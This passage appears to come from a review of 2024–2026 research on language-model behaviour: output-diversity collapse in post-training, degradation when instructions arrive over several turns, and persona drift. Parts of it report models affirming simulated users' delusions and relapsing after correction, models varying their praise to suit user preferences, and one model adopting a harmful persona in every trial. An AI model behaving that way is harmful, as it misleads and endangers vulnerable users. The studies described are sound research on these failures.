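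More general evidence also suggests that sampling settings can do little to make answers more varied. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined which next tokens could still lead to a valid answer in 14 models. A few of these good tokens held most of the probability, while many others ranked far lower, mixed with tokens that led to nonsense. A higher temperature makes all of these lower-ranked tokens more likely, and a cutoff strict enough to exclude the nonsense also removes good alternatives.

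Small losses compound over a long text. If a cutoff preserves 90% of the good continuations at each of 50 important choices, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the possible good texts can still be generated. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any method that keeps only the top-ranked tokens. They also give an example of concentration at the top, in which GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

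Changing the prompt works better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised most embedding-based measures of variety. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. However, the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of unclassifiable answers rose from 20% to about 40%. Some of the added variety may be odd phrasing, and the researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were still good.

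### Typicality bias

Why would training make a model settle on one coffee joke when many are equally good? The two-outcome result explains how a majority taste can take over. Zhang and colleagues propose a further cause: typicality bias, the preference for familiar wording. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_base(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the reply's real quality, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is an error that is the same for every reply to the prompt. The base policy's probability stands in for familiarity, because a model trained to predict a vast body of text gives conventional wording a higher probability. With this reward, the exponential-reweighting formula becomes

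π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β r_true(x, y))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If two jokes are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so only the power of π_base affects their relative odds. Suppose the base policy produces the first joke twice as often as the second. With α = 0.5 and β = 10, the exponent is 6, so training raises the odds from 2 to 1 to 2⁶, or 64 to 1. A slight preference for the familiar among raters is enough to cause this, even if they don't find the first joke funnier.

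Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of replies with equal correctness scores, the more probable reply tended to receive the higher helpfulness score. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to compute the probabilities.

These estimates are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is. Two equally correct replies may differ in clarity, and conventional wording is often clearer, so part of α may reflect real quality. The estimates also use the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. If the reward depends on the average per token, the exponent for a 100-token reply at β = 10 is 1 + 0.57 × 10/100, or about 1.06. The increase from 2:1 to 64:1 would then apply to one-word answers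 but not to replies as long as a wedding speech.

### Asking for several answers at once

The theory suggests a remedy that needs no training, which is to ask for several answers at once. The most typical response to a request for one coffee joke is a particular joke, but a request for five typically gets a varied list. Verbalized sampling asks for several answers and also for the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model's most typical response to this request is a spread of answers close to the one it learned in pretraining. In their example, five separate requests all produce the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged", while a single request for five jokes with probabilities produces five different ones.

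*Verbalized Sampling* tested this on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The scores below are 100 × (1 − average cosine similarity), averaged over several models, so higher scores mean more variety.

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

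Verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 when they came from direct requests and 3.01 when they came from verbalized sampling. Pairs from plain lists scored 2.93, so for jokes nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once.

Later comparisons cast more doubt on the value of the probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*No Single Best Model for Diversity*, 2026) asked models to list all possible answers to open-ended questions. They scored each set by adding up the quality of its distinct answers and dividing by the highest possible total. With 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request scored 11.0% and the original verbalized-sampling prompt 7.3%. The gap was narrower for a small Llama model, at 10.0% against 9.1%. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Gacha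 Decoding*, 2026) also found that lists often beat verbalized sampling, in tests that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because they tuned list length and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, compared with around 8 to 32 in earlier studies.

Asking for a list of answers increases variety but lowers quality. In Liu and colleagues' study, a randomly chosen model gave about 14 distinct answers out of 50 when asked for one at a time and 28 when asked for all of them in a list. In the lists, the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7, answers were shorter, and those near the end tended to be worse. These drawbacks are a bigger problem for speeches than for café names, where they matter little.

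Geng and colleagues have a separate program make the random choices, which avoids long lists of finished answers. The model first decides which features of the text to vary, such as a story's setting or narrator. It lists options for the first feature, the program picks one at random, and the model then lists options for the next feature that fit that choice. Once all the choices are made, the model writes the text.

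On open-ended chat requests with Opus 4.8, this method produced 7.1 times as much variety as direct requests, counting only answers of roughly normal quality or better. About 55 of its answers covered as wide a range as 256 from lists. The method keeps its advantage even when the model always picks the most likely token, because the program's random choices supply the variety. Models that follow instructions better gain more from it, although their direct answers may be more uniform. Much of the missing variety is still available in current models, but a user who makes an ordinary request won't see it.

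Almost all of this work concerns single requests. In the one conversational test in *Verbalized Sampling*, models played people whom another model tried to persuade to donate to a charity. At each turn, the model playing the person proposed several replies, and a script drew one. The sums donated were closer to those in real conversations than with direct prompting, and some of the simulated people resisted or changed their minds. Their language was still more complex than that of real participants.

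### The training stage at which variety falls

Typicality bias operates through raters' choices, so it can't explain variety lost before preference-based training begins. Researchers can check for such losses directly in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 of these checkpoints, on 15 tasks from mathematics to fiction. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in variety at each stage, measured with embeddings, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

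| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest loss of variety in both lines that use it. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between the two lines to the training data. The Think models were trained on about 2.3 million examples written by only two models, while the Instruct examples came from more sources. Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the broader data restored some of the lost variety. Little variety remained in the Think models for preference optimisation to remove, so its small effect on them doesn't show that the method is harmless.

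When the researchers made the Think models answer without the reasoning text, accuracy fell on hard tasks but the answers were no more varied overall, so the reasoning text itself did not cause the lack of variety.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers and not worth keeping. On one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the decline came from correct answers becoming more similar, and the rest came from wrong answers disappearing. On a test of following precise instructions, greater similarity among correct answers accounted for 83% of the decline. In fiction, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an automatic judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The stories' vocabulary became more varied as their content converged, so a reader who looked only at the wording could miss the change.

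These results affect how the exponential-reweighting formula applies to real assistants, because π_base is usually the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning has already made most kinds of speech rare, preference-based training starts from a narrow range, and any typicality bias narrows it further. However, Karouzos and colleagues tested only the 7-billion-parameter versions of one model family, Olmo 3, and models trained on other developers' data may lose diversity at a different stage.

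Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found a similar pattern in Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters. Stories became more varied with model size in pretrained models but less varied in instruction-tuned ones. Asking for several stories at once helped but did not close the gap. In the researchers' own training runs, variety fell as they added fine-tuning examples, which suggests that the models were learning the examples' narrow range as well as how to write a good reply.

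Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety, though. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people by asking how often two independent answers to the same question match:

R = P(two model answers match) / P(two human answers match)

For example, if people choose among three themes for a speech with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, two people choose the same theme with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. If a model's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, two of its answers share a theme with probability 0.66, so R is 0.66/0.34, or about 1.9. An R below 1 means the model's answers vary more than people's.

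Before fine-tuning, three of the four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. The work on metaphors lacks this kind of comparison with humans, although a survey question has far fewer possible answers. On programming problems, where similarity was measured by structure instead of exact matches, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's answers were more varied than those of human programmers. Fine-tuning on human answers moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1.

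Skobelev and colleagues also trained small models on artificial languages whose exact probabilities they knew. With limited data, some models were too uniform and others too varied, partly because a model trained on few examples stays close to its starting point, which may be broader or narrower than the target. This is compatible with Springer and colleagues' finding that more examples reduce variety. In both studies, fine-tuning brought the model closer to the range of its data, which was narrow in one study and came from thousands of people in the other.

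Developers who can't collect thousands of human answers to each prompt might try to preserve the variety of the pretrained model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a trained model's layers to their pretrained state, which increased the variety of correct answers in three model families. Springer and colleagues instead change the training. During pretraining, they place a short description of the topic and other features before each document, so the model learns to produce a wide range of descriptions. During fine-tuning, they exclude the descriptions from the loss, so the model learns only how to write a reply that fits one. When given a request, the trained model writes a description and then the reply. On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained base.

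## Simulated users: what goes wrong when a request unfolds over turns

Testing an assistant over a whole conversation requires someone to play the user. People are expensive and don't say exactly the same thing each time, so many researchers use a second language model instead. Its prompt usually describes a person and a goal, and a script passes messages between the two models until the simulated user reaches the goal or runs out of turns. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations and repeat each one many times. They also know what the user wants, because they chose the goal beforehand.

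### Splitting one instruction into several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) used a simulated user to compare the same tasks given in one turn and over several. The study split about 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces called shards. For one school arithmetic problem, the first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

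The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, sees all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn. It picks the piece that best fits the conversation and rephrases it. Its prompt describes a lazy user who gives short answers, volunteers little and never asks questions. If the assistant asks about something the pieces don't cover, the user may reply "I don't know". The assistant gets no warning that details will arrive later.

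A program scores each complete answer the assistant offers. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the user has no pieces left, so the assistant can have several attempts in the multi-turn version but only one in the single-turn version.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, commands for software tools, solutions to arithmetic problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about 20 documents. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each of three settings. This produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. The table shows average scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested.

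| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, putting the pieces in one message preserved 95.1% of the original score, so rewording the instruction did little harm. Revealing the pieces one at a time preserved only about 61%. Every model did worse on every task, with average losses of 34% to 50%. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

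### Aptitude and unreliability

The ten runs of each instruction let Laban and Hayashi ask whether models had become worse at the tasks or just less consistent. They calculated two numbers from the ten scores S:

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude measures how well a model performs in a good run, and unreliability measures the gap between a good run and a bad one. Moving from one turn to several reduced aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. In the multi-turn setting, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that most of the performance loss comes from unreliability.

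They illustrate the difference between aptitude and unreliability with an assistant whose average score over ten instructions falls from 90 to 60. If it now always solves six of the instructions and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead solves each of nine instructions in six or seven out of ten runs, its aptitude is still 90, but its unreliability is also 90.

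These measures are coarse when an answer can only be right or wrong, as in four of the six tasks. With the usual percentile calculation, any instruction that a model solves in two to eight of its ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. A model whose success rate fell from 80% to 20% would show no change on either measure. The small drop in aptitude therefore means only that models can still solve most of the tasks occasionally, not that they remain nearly as good at them.

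Making sampling less random did not make the models reliable in conversations. When Laban and Hayashi lowered GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0, its unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on single-turn instructions but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversations, where GPT-4o-mini did not improve at all. A different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation, and hardware rounding causes a few such differences even at a temperature of 0.

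### From an early guess to a wrong answer

The snowball problem shows how an early guess can lead to a wrong final answer. After the first four pieces, the assistant seems to know enough and may answer that Jay needs 60/20 = 3 hours. Then the user mentions the melting. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour, so he gains only 12 and needs 60/12 = 5 hours. An assistant that starts again will find this, but one that adjusts its old answer might reason that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and take another 1.2 hours to replace. It would then answer 4.2 hours, which leaves out the snowballs that melt while Jay makes the replacements.

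Laban and Hayashi give a real example of this failure, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to add up the calories in some baked goods. The instruction had six pieces, and the correct total was 85,000. At the first turn, the model described four unrelated pastries. By turn 4 it correctly interpreted the user's new information, but it also revised the figures for the pastries it had invented. Its final answer gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, which was half of the calculation.

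According to Laban and Hayashi, models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep relying on them after the user has supplied the facts. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first complete answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a conversation ends once an answer is correct. If they counted only the turns that took place, every correct first answer would fall in the last fifth.

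Other patterns in the transcripts fit the same explanation. Answers grew longer with each attempt, and even fully correct programs were 27% longer than those from single-turn runs, perhaps because they still contained code for abandoned assumptions. When a model ran the same instruction several times, the runs with the longest replies scored worst on five of the six tasks. Models also used the middle of the conversation less. In summaries written at turn 8, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for turn 2 or turn 3.

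The best evidence that an assistant's earlier replies lower its score comes from a variant in which the user repeats everything in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message with no prior conversation. The last message contained essentially the same information in both cases, so most of the 14-point gap is probably due to what the assistant had already said. Repeating all the earlier details at every turn helped less, raising the score to 65.3.

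Even splitting the instruction into just two pieces caused the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But neither model lost ground on a translation task where the user supplied two new sentences at a time. A new sentence leaves the earlier translations valid, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the assistant to collect everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new conversation.

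### Misunderstanding or lack of ability?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, describe the same failures as a breakdown in communication. They split the probability of a reply into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) · P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor reflects how well the model carries out a request it has understood, and the second reflects how well it works out what the user is asking for. Liu and colleagues argue that the first stays roughly constant over a conversation while the second gets worse. People leave things out and write in fragments, and a model may take a fragment as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction.

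They also defend guessing early. Preference-based training often penalises evasive replies, so giving a provisional answer that would suit a typical user is reasonable. This fails when the user wants something less typical.

One proposed remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice for the assistant to answer. Another model writes a short list of rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with the corresponding full instructions, using five examples per task. Under one rule, the mediator takes facts only from the user's messages and ignores the assistant's.

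The researchers tested this on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers and had the simulated user reveal the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 scored above 90% with full instructions, 48.5% in conversation and 72.6% in conversation with the mediator. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scored 94.7%, 60.8% and 81.9% in the same three conditions. Forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's conversational score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%.

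These results show that the models can do much of what they fail to do in conversation, as Laban and Hayashi's aptitude figures also suggest. They don't establish that the models fail because they misunderstand the user. The mediator clarifies the request, but it also hides the assistant's earlier answers from the assistant. When the user repeated everything at the end, GPT-4o had the complete request but still did worse than it did without the history. Reliance on earlier guesses can explain this more easily than a misunderstanding of the user's fragments can.

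Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because no model can recover a constraint that the user has left out. This is a good argument about the first few turns and real users who never mention what they care about, but it applies less well to the benchmark, where the user has stated every detail by the last turn. As support, they point out that models of very different ability lose a similar share of their score. They put this share at about 60%, but that is roughly the share that models keep in Laban and Hayashi's results.

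The mediator is also meant to learn how a particular person expresses things. The benchmark can't test this because all its conversations come from one simulated user with one set of habits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's users are too alike.

### Conversations in which each request stands alone

A low score in a long conversation may only mean that the last request was hard. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by having a model answer the same request with and without a conversation before it. The requests come from AlpacaEval, a test of single replies, and up to seven related exchanges are placed before each one. Every user message makes sense by itself, so the model doesn't need the earlier turns to answer it. An older version of GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, which are the same for every tested model.

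The benchmark produces two scores, both based on GPT-4.1's verdicts. The "Self" score is the share of comparisons in which a model's reply in conversation beats its own reply to the request alone, so 50% means the conversation makes no difference. The "Absolute" score compares the reply in conversation with GPT-4's single-turn reply, adjusted for length. It is on the same scale as the model's ordinary AlpacaEval score.

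| Model | Self | Absolute | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0 | 52.4 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2 | 18.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 82.1 | 83.5 |

Most models did somewhat worse in conversation than in a single turn, and a high single-turn score did not guarantee a small gap. The two measures sometimes disagree. Llama 3.1 8B lost most comparisons with its own single-turn replies (the Self score), yet its Absolute score was higher than its AlpacaEval score. Length could be one reason, since the Self score is not adjusted for it. A model that writes shorter replies late in a conversation could lose to its own single-turn replies because the judge favours longer ones.

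The losses here are much smaller than those in the split instructions. The scales differ, but the conversations in Graf and colleagues' test are also easier. The assistant doesn't have to combine details from several turns, and it never has to recover from its own bad guess, because another model wrote the history. The translation task also doesn't require combining details across turns, and it showed no loss. This suggests that extra turns do limited harm by themselves, and that large losses occur when an answer depends on information that arrives in pieces. Graf and colleagues also narrowed the gap for Olmo 3 by training it on multi-turn data.

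### Whether newer models still get lost

On instructions split across turns, GPT-5.2 scored lower than the older GPT-4o-mini. It kept just over half of its single-turn score, while GPT-4o-mini kept about 62%. On Graf and colleagues' Self score, by contrast, GPT-5.2 came closer to 50% than GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 Chat did.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2026), Queen and Zou repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, then estimated how much of each original effect remained by the end of that period. They found that 22 of the 50 findings had expired, meaning that no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. Difficulty with multi-turn instructions was among the 17 findings that had weakened but not disappeared, so developers can't yet assume that the gap has closed.

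Two of the outdated findings affect the explanations above. Newer models rarely miss facts in the middle of long texts, so neglect of middle turns may now matter less. They also rarely abandon a correct answer when challenged. But the same study found that models now vary their praise with the user's preferences even more than before.

### Delusional claims in isolation and in conversation

A conversation about someone's beliefs often has no final answer for a program to check. Some researchers study an extreme case, in which the user describes a delusion and the assistant may confirm it. According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), reported cases often involve a revelation or special mission, a conviction that the AI is sentient, or a romantic attachment to it. Researchers can't ethically encourage such beliefs in real people, which is another reason to simulate users.

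In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Luthra (2026) describes a small test of this kind from November. Simulated users made delusional claims over several turns to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model, and the models tended to affirm them. When Luthra presented the same claims outside the conversation, the models criticised them correctly, so they had the knowledge to object.

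Luthra then tried to correct the models during the conversation by telling them at turn 4 to be honest, telling them that their replies had made the user more confident, or asking them to assess their own behaviour. After each correction, the models openly disagreed with the user, but they returned to affirming the claims within a few turns once the simulated user resumed the original line.

Neither giving the user a senior job nor removing the emotional content made a clear difference. When the other party was an AI agent instead of a person, the model was more critical of both the claims and the agent. These comparisons used small samples, mostly with Haiku 5.5 alone, and they include the model's assessments of itself.

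Luthra's preferred explanation is that the model continues the pattern of its earlier replies, so one correction has little effect after many turns of agreement. Luthra hasn't tested this explanation, which resembles Laban and Hayashi's account of early guesses. Renewed pressure from the user could explain the relapse equally well, and so could the change of task, because a request to evaluate a claim invites criticism in a way that a person's account of their life does not. An experimenter could separate these causes by keeping the user's messages the same and replacing the assistant's earlier agreement with neutral replies.

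Longer conversations don't always make assistants more compliant. 404 Media reported on a study with a simulated delusional user in which the assistants that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the chats went on. Claude and the newest GPT model at the time were the safest, while Grok and Gemini did worst. The growing caution fits Luthra's explanation, since a model that continues its own pattern would also continue a cautious one. It fits equally well if the models were responding to evidence that built up over several turns that something was wrong.

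A related problem appears when a user is also in distress. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared how assistants respond to distress in matched conversations with and without delusional beliefs. Models recognised the distress in both cases but, as in Luthra's test, recognising the problem was not enough to produce a good reply. The paper reports that they often failed to intervene safely when the distress was mixed with delusion.

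### How closely simulated users resemble people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users with real ones. In the study, 451 people worked through the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles customer-service requests, and 31 language-model simulators were run on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Assistants therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. The simulators also gave the assistants more positive feedback than people did.

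Better simulators can come closer to real users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) uses 909 conversations in which people worked with assistants on mathematics tutoring or document writing. The best simulators received a profile of each person's background and writing style, and their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings on both tasks. That is probably enough to tell a strong assistant from a weak one, but not to rank two similar ones. An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulator may also learn habits that don't suit people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines this effect and notes that most such training still relies on a role-playing language model.

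Laban and Hayashi think their simulation understates the problem, because their simulated user always supplies every detail eventually and never gives up in frustration. But the user also doesn't volunteer corrections, which could make the simulation overstate the problem, since a real person would probably object if the assistant made up four pastries. The finding that simulators are too cooperative doesn't settle which effect is larger, because Laban and Hayashi told theirs to be lazy.

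The size of the 39% drop therefore depends on the simulated user. The comparison between one message and several depends on it less, because the model gets the same information either way. Laban and Hayashi checked 200 conversations by hand and found that simulator or scoring errors had affected the result in only about 2%. This check doesn't measure how often real users spread a request over several turns. In an earlier study that Laban and Hayashi cite, people who had to put a complete instruction to a chatbot in their own words conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

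Graf and colleagues' results depend less on how a simulated user behaves, because the user's messages are fixed in advance. Scores did change when a weaker model wrote the replies in the history, although the ranking of models mostly stayed the same.

Luthra's result depends most on the simulation. The relapse occurred after the simulated user returned to the original claims, but a real person might have accepted the correction, argued with it or left. How people access the model may also matter. Researchers usually use a programming interface, while most people use an app, which can add its own instructions and features. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both routes with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, because researchers almost never test the apps.

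None of the split instructions asked for creative writing, and Laban and Hayashi leave open whether models get lost there too. A researcher could split the request for a wedding speech in the same way, with one piece for the length, one for the two grandmothers and one for the childhood story to leave out. The simulated user would know all of these from the start and reveal them on schedule, but the man in the example discovers what he wants by reading drafts. By turn 19 he wants something that no list of pieces for a speech would contain.

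## Experiments on persona drift and how to limit it

Luthra's models went back to affirming delusions a few turns after each correction, which raises the question of how firmly an assistant holds any character during a conversation. Training gives the assistant a default character, which a system prompt can change, for example by asking for a formal or sarcastic tone. Persona drift can therefore mean departing from either the trained character or the instructed one, and researchers have observed both.

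### Two chatbots with different instructions

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One copy might be told to reply only in French and the other to respond with lots of joy. To test the first copy in a given round (one message from each side), the researchers replaced its partner's latest message with a question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then estimated the probability that the answer was in French. Each of the 100 instructions in the benchmark has its own program, so the scores don't depend on a person or an automatic judge.

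Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its instructions less and less, with a significant decline within eight rounds. It also gradually adopted its partner's instruction, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that drift came from the attention mechanism, which weights the earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply after each message from its conversation partner. If attention had been spread evenly over all the text, the share would have declined smoothly, with a 100-token prompt receiving 10% of the attention at 1,000 tokens and 5% at 2,000.

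Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This kept the model closer to its instructions but lowered its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better in later rounds, but it uses up context space. The success of split-softmax is consistent with the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because strengthening the prompt could help regardless of what had weakened it.

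### Sarcastic and cold assistants

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (June 2026), Reani, Zhang and Tian tracked instructed styles through much longer conversations. They used 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. On each of three models, they ran every script once with no persona instruction, once with a system prompt asking for sound advice in a mocking tone, and once with a prompt asking for a cold, machine-like tone. An automatic judge scored the 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on each of five qualities.

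The researchers then measured how far each instructed reply was from the same model's uninstructed reply to the same message:

D = |score with the persona − score without it|

For sarcasm, they averaged D over harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. For coldness, they averaged it over empathic language and human-likeness. When D falls, the instructed assistant is becoming more like the default one.

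| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini lost about 60% of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of its sarcasm. All three became warmer under the cold prompt but kept 72–85% of the original distance. The changes were slow. On the fitted trend, 20 user messages would reduce GPT-4o mini's cold distance by about 0.15 points, so a user might not notice in a conversation of ordinary length.

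Reani and colleagues find it understandable that sarcasm fades, but they worry that coldness fades too. They argue that the provider's preferred warmth gradually overrides the choice of a user who may have good reasons to want impersonal medical information. The experiment can't establish this cause, since a model would also return to its default if its instructions just lost influence. A persistent persona isn't always desirable, either. In a separate test with a harmful persona, Gemini complied in all 100 trials, while the other two models' safeguards blocked or overrode the persona every time.

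The exact sizes of the changes are uncertain for several reasons. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the user messages and judged all the replies, including its own, as it was one of the three models tested. The judge also saw human-rated examples matched to the persona and the stage of the conversation, and differences between those examples may have affected the comparison of early and late replies. Its human-likeness scores differed from the average human rating by 2 points, more than any measured change in human-likeness. A sliding window also removed older messages from the models' context, so some of the change may come from losing early replies in the requested style.

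In Luthra's explanation, a model continues the pattern of its earlier replies, so a run of sarcastic replies should have kept the sarcasm going. If the fading isn't just an effect of the sliding window, some other influence must have outweighed the pattern in two of the three models.

### Reminding a model of its role

The easiest remedy is to repeat the instructions during the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models playing a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about a school day. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, held 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, the same four models rated the latest messages on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire. Drift meant a change in the student's symptoms from their initial level.

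Repeating the whole persona description reduced the rate of drift by 35–38% compared with no intervention. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22–27%. In both cases, the added text was in the model's context only for its next reply. Waiting until the ratings had changed before intervening worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

A more specific correction reduced drift by 87%. Another language model received the student's original and current scores for every symptom, then wrote two to four sentences about what to change. This shows that a model can return to a behaviour when given a precise description of it. The 87% figure may overstate how well the whole character was preserved, because the corrections used the same 18 scores that the researchers used to measure success. The corrections also tried to restore the behaviour from the first four turns,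 which may not have matched the persona description.

### The Assistant Axis

Judges can detect drift only once it affects the wording. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the models' activations, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had to build the measurement first:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and obtained five system prompts for each.
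2. Each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asks how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work.
3. An automatic judge removed answers in which the model had not taken on the role.
4. The researchers averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining answers. This average is the role vector.
5. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers to the same questions, then subtracted the mean of the role vectors from the result.

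The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default assistant's answers minus the average for the roles. It is a direction in activation space that points from the average role towards the default assistant. If each activation had only two numbers, the default answers might average (6, 2) and the roles (2, 2). The difference would be (4, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A reply with activations (3, 4) would then have a position of 3 on the axis, between the average role's 2 and the default assistant's 6. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

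When Lu and colleagues analysed the role vectors without labelling which answers were the default, the main direction of variation was similar to the axis. This suggests that the axis is not an arbitrary result of the subtraction. The main direction ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant close to one end. It ordered the roles in much the same way in all three models.

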